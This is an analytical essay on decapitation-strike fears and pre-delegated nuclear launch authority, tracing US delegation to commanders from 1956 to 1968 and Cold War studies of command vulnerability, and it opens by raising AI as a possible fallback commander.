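# Fear of leadership strikes, pre-delegated launch authority, and the case of AI as a fallback commander

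## Why fear of losing leaders creates pressure to delegate

A decapitation strike aims to kill a state's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, so that nobody orders retaliation. Nuclear-armed states have worried about such attacks since the early Cold War. They can try to keep their leaders alive and in contact. They can also arrange retaliation in advance, either by permitting officers to retaliate under stated conditions without a fresh order (pre-delegation) or by building a system that orders or enables retaliation when it detects an attack and can no longer reach the leadership (a "dead hand"). President Eisenhower secretly gave American commanders this kind of permission in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union later built a dead hand called Perimeter. The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 was a recent example of what these states fear. It also made it more pressing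 to ask whether a state that fears such an attack would give an AI system similar authority, to take effect only when the usual commanders fall silent. No state has publicly done so.

In the United States, no official or commander can order the launch of any of the country's nearly four thousand nuclear warheads without the president's express authorization (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). This rule, which most people would regard as a safety feature, also gives an attacker a reason to target the president. An attacker would have to find submarines at sea and hit silos spread across several states to destroy the weapons, but might be able to stop the president from ordering their use by hitting one building or aircraft.

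During the Cold War, the political scientist John Steinbruner (1986) argued in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* that weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack in fairly large numbers, but the organisations that direct them would not. He reported estimates that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, and thought 1 percent would probably be enough. Arsenals were several times larger then, so the percentages do not apply today, but command systems may well still be more vulnerable than the weapons they control.

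A large arsenal does not guarantee a second strike (retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack), because that requires both surviving weapons and a valid order. A fully armed submarine under strict central control is no deterrent if nobody is left to command it. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weak command systems undermine the assumption, common in writing on nuclear strategy, that a secure second strike is easy to obtain.

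A leader can also lose the means of command without being killed, even if the attacker doesn't intend it. When a man with a handgun shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the president lost contact with the military aide who followed him everywhere, and hospital staff threw away the clothes that held the card with his authorization codes. Knight-Boyle recounts that the FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. The lapse did no harm, because there was no nuclear attack that day and the vice president was alive.

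The political scientist Feaver told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that adversaries have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis if they believe a clever first strike could make an arsenal unusable. The state that expects such a strike also has a reason to act quickly. Steinbruner thought that both superpowers badly wanted to avoid war, but that either might start one if its leaders concluded they were about to lose control of their forces anyway.

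### The always/never dilemma

A state that fears losing its leaders can let more people give the launch order, but nuclear planners have resisted this because of what Feaver calls the always/never dilemma: weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one demand hurt the other. Arceneaux gives the example of pre-delegating to lower commanders, which speeds up the response to an attack but removes layers of authorisation that would have stopped an unwanted launch. He also notes that adding layers of oversight makes an unwanted launch less likely, but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to decapitation. According to Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, American officials use the terms positive control for "always" and negative control for "never".

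The standard terms for the two approaches, assertive and delegative control, also come from Feaver's work. Under assertive control, the political centre keeps a tight hold on the weapons through codes, procedures and sometimes the physical separation of warheads from missiles. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can use them without further help from above. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes an assertive force as one that fails safe without central input and a delegative force as one that fails deadly. (NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, is the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings up to leaders and orders down to weapons.) In his Senate testimony, Feaver said that a force nobody can use when it is needed "fails impotent", and he warned that design features which raise that risk could undermine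 deterrence.

Both labels describe a state's arrangements at one moment, though, and states move between them. Somebody in uniform must eventually be able to fire the weapon, so every state cedes that ability at some point, and Narang argues that the useful question is when. Arceneaux also sorts states by when they delegate, which may be in peacetime, early in a crisis (he calls this conditional control), or only late in a war. He finds three dangers in delegating early in a crisis, even though it seems a sensible compromise. An enemy may read the preparations as a plan to attack, political oversight weakens just as the crisis begins, and the handover takes place when everyone is least sure what is happening. Early-crisis delegation also does little against a decapitation strike that comes without a preceding crisis, since control is still centralised at that point.

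Tight control can also undermine itself, which Feaver calls a "paradox of control." When superiors impose restrictions that could stop subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates invent ways around them, and the superiors may not know. A system with assertive formal rules can therefore be partly delegative in practice.

### Five remedies

The least radical remedy is to leave the decision with the same leader and spend money on keeping that leader alive and connected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from 2025 through 2034. Part of the system is the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command centre if an attack destroys the ones on the ground. The Air Force keeps one ready to take off within minutes. Protection gives leaders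 more time without giving anyone new the power to start a war. But Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, judge that hardening communications against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers knew how. The older American equipment was also largely immune to cyberattack because nobody had connected it to the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects its modern replacements to be more exposed.

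Succession of command passes a dead or missing leader's full authority to someone else, so an attacker has to find more people. Feaver and Geers doubt that the American version would work fast enough. The line runs from the vice president through two congressional leaders to the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill or isolate many of them together, and few would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Some states have a quicker arrangement called devolution. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes procedures that automatically pass launch authority to another office, such as a minister, even when constitutional succession is impossible. Fast handovers risk confusion about who is in charge. Feaver and Geers warn that if communications with several officials fail, return and fail again, a country could end up with "multiple presidents".

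A successor who can order a launch alone makes decapitation harder, but requiring the president to get a second official's consent makes it easier, because killing either one blocks a reply. Knight-Boyle raises this objection to proposals for a two-person launch decision, which supporters offer as a check on a reckless president.

**Launch on warning.** A leader can also give the order after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. This lets the leader decide while still alive and launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. However, an American president would have less than ten minutes to decide, by estimates that Knight-Boyle cites, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. The United States checks a warning against two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. The satellites detect a launch almost at once, but the radars may need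 about ten minutes to pick up a missile in flight, so a president could order a launch before radar confirms the attack. Launch on warning does not help if the leader is killed without warning, by a bomb in a bunker or a missile fired from close by.

Some former officials want to give up the option. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue that deterrence doesn't require an immediate response and that a president with more time is less likely to blunder into war. They would also take land-based missiles off alert. Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that two countries with missiles off alert would race to ready them in a crisis, and the first to finish might be tempted to fire.

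A leader can pre-delegate launch authority to officers by writing the order in advance and attaching conditions. Feaver and Geers give a fair account of the advantages. An enemy can no longer disarm the state by cutting communications with the capital. The legal chain of command holds because the officer acts under the president's own instructions, and the president can take the authority back if contact returns. The arrangement is also "essentially free" compared with hardened networks.

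The features that make pre-delegation useful also make it dangerous. It exists for cases in which the officer cannot reach anyone, so he must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. As Feaver and Geers point out, he could therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. The instructions also have to cover situations that the people writing them can barely imagine. If they are specific, they may not fit the war that comes, but if they are loose, a general has to interpret them. The United States gradually withdrew its pre-delegations. Robert Kehler, a former head of the US nuclear command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits", though better warning and communications had also made the practice easier to give up.

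A state can also automate some or all of the officer's part. A machine doesn't panic or have political ambitions, and an attacker can't disable it by finding and killing an officer. But the state loses a person who might notice that something is wrong. Feaver told the Senate that for decades engineers have been able to remove humans from the launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders has understood that doing so would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He granted that people bring risks of their own, but argued that they also bring the chance to catch a mistake.

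### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how these remedies trade off against each other. Let d be the chance that an attack silences everyone able to give the order before anyone gives it, and let r be the chance that a fallback then retaliates. Retaliation fails only if both things go wrong: the attack silences the leaders, and the fallback does nothing. The chance of that is d(1 − r), so

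probability of retaliation = 1 − d(1 − r).

The numbers below are invented, and no real state's figures lie behind them.

| | No fallback (r = 0) | Fallback with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak protection (d = 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Strong protection (d = 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.995 |

A state in the top left corner has a serious problem that either a fallback or better protection alone would nearly solve. Bunkers, successors and launch on warning can substitute for delegation because they lower d, while pre-delegation and automation raise r. An attacker who cares only about the chance of retaliation will hardly notice the difference between 0.95 and 0.96.

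Under the formula, a fallback adds d × r to the chance of retaliation. This increase is 0.36 with weak protection and 0.045 with strong protection. The danger that a fallback fires by mistake or without authority in peacetime doesn't shrink in the same way, so a state that has already protected its leaders well takes on much the same hazard for about an eighth of the benefit.

This argument against delegation is not conclusive, for two reasons. First, a state may not have the money to reach d = 0.05. Narang observes that few states can afford anything like the American command system, and a poor state with a powerful enemy next door may find that pre-delegation is the only remedy it can afford. Second, deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a secret fallback cannot protect the leadership, even if it may avenge it. Yet Feaver and Geers note that a state that reveals too much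 helps the enemy work out how to defeat the arrangement.

The value of r is also easy to overestimate. It is the chance that the fallback works given that an attack has already silenced the leadership, and an attack that heavy may have wrecked the fallback's sensors and radio links too. A system that works nine times out of ten in exercises could do much worse in a real attack.

### What a fallback can hold

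Delegating the launch decision means handing over three things: the judgement that an attack has happened, the authority to respond, and the physical ability to launch.

States normally separate attack warning, the authority to order a launch, and the ability to carry it out. In the United States, a warning network combines satellite and radar data to assess whether an attack is under way, the president holds the authority, and crews in silos and submarines turn the keys. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, stress that authority differs from ability, and that in most if not all nuclear states the legal authority rests with people far senior to those who could carry out a launch. The two also involve different codes. Authenticating codes show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while enabling codes unlock the missiles and warheads.

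Submarine crews can have the means to launch without the authority. For much of the Cold War, an American crew could have fired its missiles without any message from Washington, though it had no general right to do so. The Pentagon did not finish fitting coded locks to those missiles until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. British crews still carry everything they need to launch, Narang writes.

An officer with pre-delegated power must judge that the conditions in his instructions have been met, have the right to act on them, and have the codes. A machine could be given only part of this role. It might judge that an attack has happened and release the enabling codes to a crew, leaving the last step to people. This may be much safer than a machine that fires by itself, but launch officers in an underground bunker have no way to check whether the attack is real. They can check that a message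 is authentic, but they have almost no information about why an order has reached them, as Knight-Boyle points out, and they generally presume that it is lawful.

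## American presidents authorise commanders in advance, 1956 to 1968

American pre-delegation began with air defence and at first had little to do with fear that the president would be killed. In the mid-1950s, an anti-aircraft weapon could easily miss a fast bomber at high altitude. Planners wanted to compensate with small nuclear warheads, which only had to explode near the bomber. But any use of a nuclear weapon needed the president's explicit consent, and the bombers might arrive before anyone obtained it.

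In February 1955 a panel of outside experts under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of air defence and to let the military fire them without asking. The panel thought this fairly safe, since the warheads were small, would go off high in the air, and together had about the yield of one strategic bomb. Its advice is among the papers in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). (The Archive is a research institute in Washington that has pressed for the release of secret papers on this subject since the early 1990s.)

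Officials also had some evidence that getting permission could be slow. The Department of Defense (1956) reminded Eisenhower that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown that authorisation and notification could lag badly, even without an attack to disrupt them. The exercise concerned moving weapons out of civilian custody, which did not authorise their use, but a request to fire would presumably have met similar delays.

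Eisenhower argued for speed at a National Security Council meeting in February 1956. According to the record quoted by Knight-Boyle, he asked the council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him, and whether such a man would not use every weapon at hand. On 18 April (19 April in some papers), Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons against air attack on the United States and its coastal approaches. Revised engagement rules put this into practice in December.

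The arrangement soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a news magazine that the president had approved the use, "without reference to anybody", of any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft. He added that his people would probably be on the phone to someone when it went off. Under this authority, Partridge could fire without asking the president first, even if the president was alive and reachable by phone. Hardly anyone reacted until the *New York Times* picked up the story a year later.

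### Widening the authority, 1957 to 1959

The next round of drafting addressed the fear of losing the president. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 paper that let a commander act when he could not obtain a decision from the president, or when he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. Other officers can check whether a line to Washington is dead, but whether there is time to use a working line is a judgement the commander makes alone and under attack.

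Three months later, two State Department officials advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack cut communication with the president (Smith and Bowie, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1957). Eisenhower approved the new authorisation on 22 May 1957.

In September 1958, James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, compared the new authorisation with the 1956 document in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written for the White House. The new authorisation, issued thirteen months after the first, kept the air-defence provision. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters against Soviet-bloc or Chinese attack, and a provision for responding to a nuclear attack on the continental United States,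 including by retaliation.

The authorisation could not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had accepted them and Eisenhower had approved them, which took until late 1959. At a meeting in June 1958, the State Department raised the political value of presidential control of the weapons. Dulles did not press this point, but he did press his concern about the allies. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that Dulles feared the instructions would leak and that allied governments would then restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. To keep the instructions secret, Eisenhower planned to let only six or seven top commanders read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

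Eisenhower told the same meeting that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. In December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, he objected to commanders passing the authority down, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, about wording that might give the Pentagon "license", and asked him to meet the commanders in person and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

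In Burr's reading, Eisenhower could tolerate the risks of authorising commanders in advance because he trusted his senior officers and thought the Soviet leadership would not choose its own destruction. Early nuclear use in a major European war was also a normal part of American planning at the time.

### What the instructions allowed

Around December 1959, the Joint Chiefs of Staff turned the general instructions into separate orders for each senior commander. The commanders with authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The 1957 authorisation allowed authority to extend further down the chain of command where necessary, but not below the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces.

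If the United States came under nuclear attack, the president was to order retaliation, on the assumption that he would know about as much of the attack as the Pentagon did. The secretary of defense or the top commanders could order it themselves only if immediate communication between the president and the responsible defence officials had become impossible, according to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of the general instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gave the head of Strategic Air Command his version of the instructions. He held authority only if the emergency clearly did not allow the president or a successor to decide the case.

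A further clause covers cases where prescribed procedures have confirmed the attack and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs either. Censors have blacked out what he was to do then, but the Archive says it is generally known that the head of Strategic Air Command would have ordered an attack on Soviet territory. The authority was to lapse as soon as anyone could reach the president or his successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets, a safeguard that is impossible with missiles.

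How would a commander know that the attack was real? Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that he "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, asked for rather less. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them all. Only once he had established that communications were impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Under this clause silence did two jobs: it gave the commander the authority to act, and it stood in for the evidence that there was something to act on. (Much of the surrounding text is missing, so other checks may have applied.)

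The rules for defending American forces abroad were looser about what counted as an attack. Lay quotes the 1958 draft, which defined it as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or to major American forces. Burr lists the examples in the later version, which include a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces on an area occupied by major American forces. Apart from mentioning missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

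Lay found several unresolved problems in the draft. It counted a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether the attacker might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country. It also allowed strikes on all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, such a "defence" could amount to retaliation.

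The surviving records show some limits on targets and scale. The February 1957 draft restricted commanders to military targets and to the size and number of weapons necessary, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Under the version in force in the early 1960s, commanders who could not reach the president could strike the forces attacking them overseas, but could strike the Soviet Union itself only if the United States was also under attack. The Archive argues that presidents wanted this rule to keep a conflict such as a fight over Berlin from automatically becoming a general war. It also acknowledges that the 1960 war plan conflicted with this aim by calling for massive nuclear use from the start, and that nobody knows whether Moscow would have helped keep such a war limited.

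The original authorisation required the country concerned to consent to some uses involving allied territory. The 1958 draft instead made these uses "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any". Lay saw that this was a significant change, because a commander now needed consent only where an agreement required it. Eisenhower also had the State Department review the existing agreements and revise, as it saw fit, any that hindered American forces from defending themselves.

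Much of this record is still secret. The published copy of the Atlantic order omits six of its eleven pages entirely, and the copy of the Strategic Air Command order omits three of nine. Censors removed all the text setting limits on retaliation from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. An appeals panel released most of the general instructions in 2001, but some text stayed secret, apparently because the Pentagon objected that it related to war plans still in effect.

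### Authority passed further down in the Pacific

John F. Kennedy inherited the arrangement in January 1961. Ten days after he took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian attack could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president.

Bundy may have learned this partly from Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), Ellsberg recalls briefing Bundy that month on what he had learned in 1959 and 1960, when a Navy-sponsored study took him to every American command post in the Pacific. He told Bundy that Eisenhower had delegated authority to the theatre commanders in case an attack on Washington or the president's own incapacity paralysed the response. (Eisenhower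 had suffered both a heart attack and a stroke in office.) The Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had then delegated the authority further down, under similar conditions. The link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, as did the one between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

If that figure is right, each link went silent about 365 times a year, and none of those silences was caused by a Soviet attack. Any rule that treats silence as evidence of attack has to allow for how often links fail without one. The order to the Atlantic commander required him to try every other channel first, which would have screened out most ordinary failures. This check would have worked less well in a crisis, with nervous officers and crowded circuits.

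The different parts of Ellsberg's account are not equally well documented. Declassified papers confirm the delegation to senior commanders, and he deserves credit for having described it early. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported his claims six years before the scholarly reference that Burr thought was perhaps the earliest in print. (Ellsberg dates the delegation to 1958, when the instructions were still in draft. He also told reporters that he had seen an authorisation to the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting, which would be a different document from the Joint Chiefs' orders.)

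The evidence for Felt's order to his subordinates is Ellsberg's recollection of what he learned on the spot. His account is plausible, because Eisenhower worried about exactly this in December 1958, and the lowest level of delegation allowed by the 1957 authorisation was low enough to include a fleet commander, given presidential approval. But if Felt acted without that approval, he went against what Eisenhower wanted.

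The most alarming detail is also the weakest evidence of delegation. Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and targets in Russia and China. The newspaper presented this as a case of majors holding presidential authority, but Ellsberg reported that the major "felt he could order these planes into action". An officer's belief that he has authority doesn't show that anyone delegated it to him, though he may be able to launch an attack without it if he has the bombs and pilots and no lock prevents the weapons' use.

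### Coded locks

The remedy for an officer in the major's position was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Before such locks, only discipline, guards and procedure stopped someone who held a weapon from using it without authority.

The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* gives the sequence of decisions. A presidential memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO dates from June 1962, the project received the highest national priority in March 1963, and a paper on a lock for the Minuteman, a land-based missile, followed that August. These decisions came too late to affect the aircraft Ellsberg saw in 1959 and 1960. The titles of the early papers suggest that they also left out weapons in the Pacific, missile submarines and Strategic Air Command's bombers. The submarine missiles did not all have coded locks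 until 1997.

A commander with pre-delegated power needs the codes himself, so a lock restrains only the officers below him and does not settle who should hold authority. A president who wanted both locks and pre-delegation therefore had to put codes outside Washington. Eisenhower's worry about "license" in the wording now also applied to the choice of who kept the codes.

### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

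Despite Bundy's warning, Kennedy left the instructions in place. Ellsberg said in Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine* that Kennedy "chose to renew" the delegation, but the National Security Archive says he let it stand or tacitly reaffirmed it, and gives no recorded reason. The most likely reason is that cancelling the instructions, while restoring civilian control, would also have restored the chance that one attack on Washington would stop retaliation. Better communications and airborne command posts eventually gave presidents another way to reduce that risk, but they took time.

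The instructions were therefore in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The head of North American air defence, General John Gerhart, reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases, and asked whether the rules for Florida, which permitted only conventional weapons, overrode that authority. The Chiefs answered that Florida was to stay non-nuclear unless a pattern of attacks elsewhere showed that a wider war had begun. Superiors could evidently narrow a pre-delegation in a crisis, at least while communications worked. They had less control over which warheads the units had available. Gerhart pointed out that most of the country's Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units had no conventional warheads, and an Army general who checked learned that only 34 sites had any, with two each.

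Three months later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told colleagues that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated pre-delegation instructions. Johnson did so on 26 March, on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

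Notes from Johnson's briefing that month also show how informally officials treated succession. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that if commanders could reach neither the president nor the vice president, power was to pass to McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, and the planners had apparently skipped the Speaker of the House, who was next in line by law.

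*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written in September 1964, is the clearest description of the whole arrangement and sets out the four emergencies that the instructions covered. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had raised the subject in the election campaign, and Johnson had replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. The day before writing the memorandum, Bundy advised Johnson that this statement was inaccurate and open to a charge of deception, but Johnson never corrected it.

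| Emergency | Did the commander have to try the president first? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
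| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom to use weapons that would explode over the ocean or in the upper atmosphere, and the least to use weapons that would destroy cities. Bundy traced this pattern to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

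### The 1968 revision

The arrangement, now code-named Furtherance, came up again in the Cabinet Room on 14 October 1968. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, explained that the instructions dealt with the release of nuclear weapons if "the President has been killed or cannot be found", and he recommended three changes.

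Under the old orders, an attack on the United States called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The new orders would let commanders respond against only one of them and limit the response, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would also call for a conventional response to a conventional attack, instead of a nuclear one. The instructions would consist of two documents, the second summarising American nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, supported the change and told Johnson of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

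Burr calls the old response nearly automatic. People would still have fired the weapons, but the orders apparently told a commander to launch one enormous attack whatever had happened and whoever had done it. The records disagree about the targets. Bundy's summary of 1964 mentions only the Soviet Union, while Clifford's account adds China. Burr suggests that the 1964 instructions simply lacked an explicit exemption for China. If so, for four years the instructions could have led commanders to kill a very large number of people in a country that had not attacked.

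It is unclear why officials fixed this only in the last months of Johnson's presidency. By then the Soviet Union could answer a massive strike with one of its own, which made an all-out response to an ambiguous attack look much worse than it had in 1959. The revised orders also set out how a senior commander's personal authority would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, and named the Pacific commander as one of those covered. This shows that within a decade the Pentagon had formal rules for a problem similar to the one in Ellsberg's story about Felt, though it does not prove the story.

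### How much of this was fear of decapitation

Bundy's four emergencies called for advance authority for different reasons. The two air and sea defence cases would have needed it even if Washington had been indestructible and its communications perfect, because a commander with bombers on his radar has no time to ask the president. Retaliation would not have needed it under those conditions, since the commander was supposed to ask first and could act alone only if nobody answered. Defence of forces abroad falls in between, because the commander had to try to reach the president but could stop trying in order to save his command.

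The need for a fast response started the policy and justified the part that covered the most routine weapons, those for air defence, which the historian Christopher Bright says made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. Knight-Boyle, who gives response time as the rationale for pre-delegation, is right about its origin. But commanders received the authority to destroy the Soviet Union without a presidential order because of the fear that there might be no president to give one, or no way to receive it.

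That second fear is harder to split into its parts. The legible text of the order to Strategic Air Command gives the reason that an attack might disrupt communications, and does not mention anyone trying to kill the president. But the Archive's historians describe the 1959 instructions as meant for a Soviet attack on Washington that killed the leadership, and Clifford put the president's death first in 1968. Both descriptions can be true, because a commander who hears nothing cannot tell whether the president is dead or the cable has failed. Bad radio links made the fear of decapitation worse, but they would have justified some delegation overseas even without that fear.

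Later events give some further support to the idea that the two motives were separable. The United States retired its last nuclear air-defence weapons in 1986, which removed the original reason for pre-delegation. Yet research by Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst whom the Archive cites, indicates that some form of pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s.

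## Planning and fearing attacks on command, 1969 to 1983

By the 1970s both superpowers could hide or harden most of their weapons, but command systems were harder to protect. A transmitter that can reach a submerged submarine needs a huge antenna, and a headquarters on the ground is fixed in place. Hays recounts that both countries were also fitting missiles with several warheads that could hit different targets. An attacker could therefore easily spare some for command posts.

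Submarines also shortened the warning. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, estimated that a missile fired from just off the American coast could arrive within ten minutes, against thirty for one launched from Soviet soil. (Carter was a physicist who later became secretary of defense, and no relation of the president.)

The Soviet Union had rejected pre-delegation, the remedy that Eisenhower chose. Blair (2014), a former American missile officer, writes that it was anathema in a political culture of control from the top. An attack that killed both the political leaders and the General Staff might have left nobody with the authority to retaliate. In the early 1980s the leaders were also ill. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, in early 1984. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* quotes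 a presidential advisory board's judgement that these successions held the Soviet authority to release nuclear weapons "captive".

### Four studies of American command

Between 1981 and 1985, four analysts published studies of how American command might fail. Steinbruner made an earlier version of his argument in "Nuclear Decapitation" (winter 1981–82). He thought fifty weapons would probably stop anyone from directing American forces to a coherent purpose, though individual crews could still do terrible damage in reply. His argument implied that the United States should protect its command system before buying more missiles.

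In 1981 Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, asked whether leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. American doctrine by then called for strikes on chosen targets at chosen times, which takes far more communication than one order to fire everything. According to Lin's (1983) condensation of his paper in *ARMS-D Vol 1 #12*, an early electronic newsletter, Ball thought that 2 percent of the Soviet Union's warheads could leave the Americans unable to mount a coordinated and measured response. The attackers would target ground command posts, control facilities and the bases that support flying command posts, and would set off a few explosions at high altitude to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a whole continent.

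Ball thought a president could still retaliate after such an attack, but would have to choose between massive retaliation and none because the attack would have destroyed the limited nuclear options. He doubted that new equipment would fix this, because aircraft have to land, some antennas have to be large, and the Soviet Union could cancel out most improvements cheaply. He recommended looking for non-nuclear ways to do what the limited options were meant to do.

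Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) focuses more on the crisis before an attack. Each side's warning network monitored the other's forces, so an alert that one country meant as a precaution could set off an alert in the other, which the first country would then detect. Two frightened governments could lose control of events before any warhead landed, so the number of warheads matters less to this argument. It suggests restraint in alerting forces as the remedy. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* credits Bracken with a credible early account of the fundamental issues, at a time when officials kept most of the details secret.

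Blair reached the gloomiest conclusion, arguing in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that weak command ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. He recommended that the United States first make sure its command system would survive long enough to retaliate promptly, then work toward being able to delay any retaliation for at least 24 hours. A system that can wait a day has much less need for launch on warning or pre-delegated launch authority, because there is time to find a surviving leader and work out what happened.

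Ball and Blair disagreed about whether a simple order to retaliate would get through, which is the point that matters most for deterrence. The government had evidence on this but kept it secret. When Blair wrote a study of decapitation for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Pentagon raised its classification so high that he could no longer read it. An official collected copies to burn. One senior officer called it "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen", according to Time's *Dangerous Document*.

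Much later the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained several of the government's own decapitation studies. As Blair describes them, all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Blair had argued this for years, so he is not neutral, but the studies do seem to support him.

Ashton Carter used invented numbers to show why a limited nuclear war might go wrong. He listed eight steps that must succeed after the Soviet decision to attack. Soviet forces carry out the attack as ordered, American sensors record it correctly, American leaders understand its purpose, their orders arrive, and American forces carry them out. Soviet sensors then record the reply correctly, Soviet leaders interpret it correctly, and the order to stop reaches Soviet forces. If each step has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that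 all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, so the war would more likely than not depart from the plan even though each step is quite reliable.

### American plans to attack Soviet command

The United States feared an attack on its leaders and also planned attacks on Soviet leaders. Guidance that the secretary of defense signed in April 1974 already listed political and military leadership among the targets of major attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). President Carter took office in 1977 and found the inherited war plans too rigid. That March his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listed the president's vulnerability to a nuclear strike among the problems the Pentagon needed to solve.

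Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 on 25 July 1980. The State Department's edition of *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* shows that he wanted the option of putting the main weight of a first response on "military and control targets", which included military command and communications. The directive listed the Soviet "political control system" separately, and planners had to prepare attacks on it that a president could order at once or withhold for a relatively long time.

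Officials who favoured this approach believed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, so these officials wanted to threaten the forces and means of control the Soviets would need to win. Historians have since found that Soviet leaders had little confidence that their country would survive a nuclear war.

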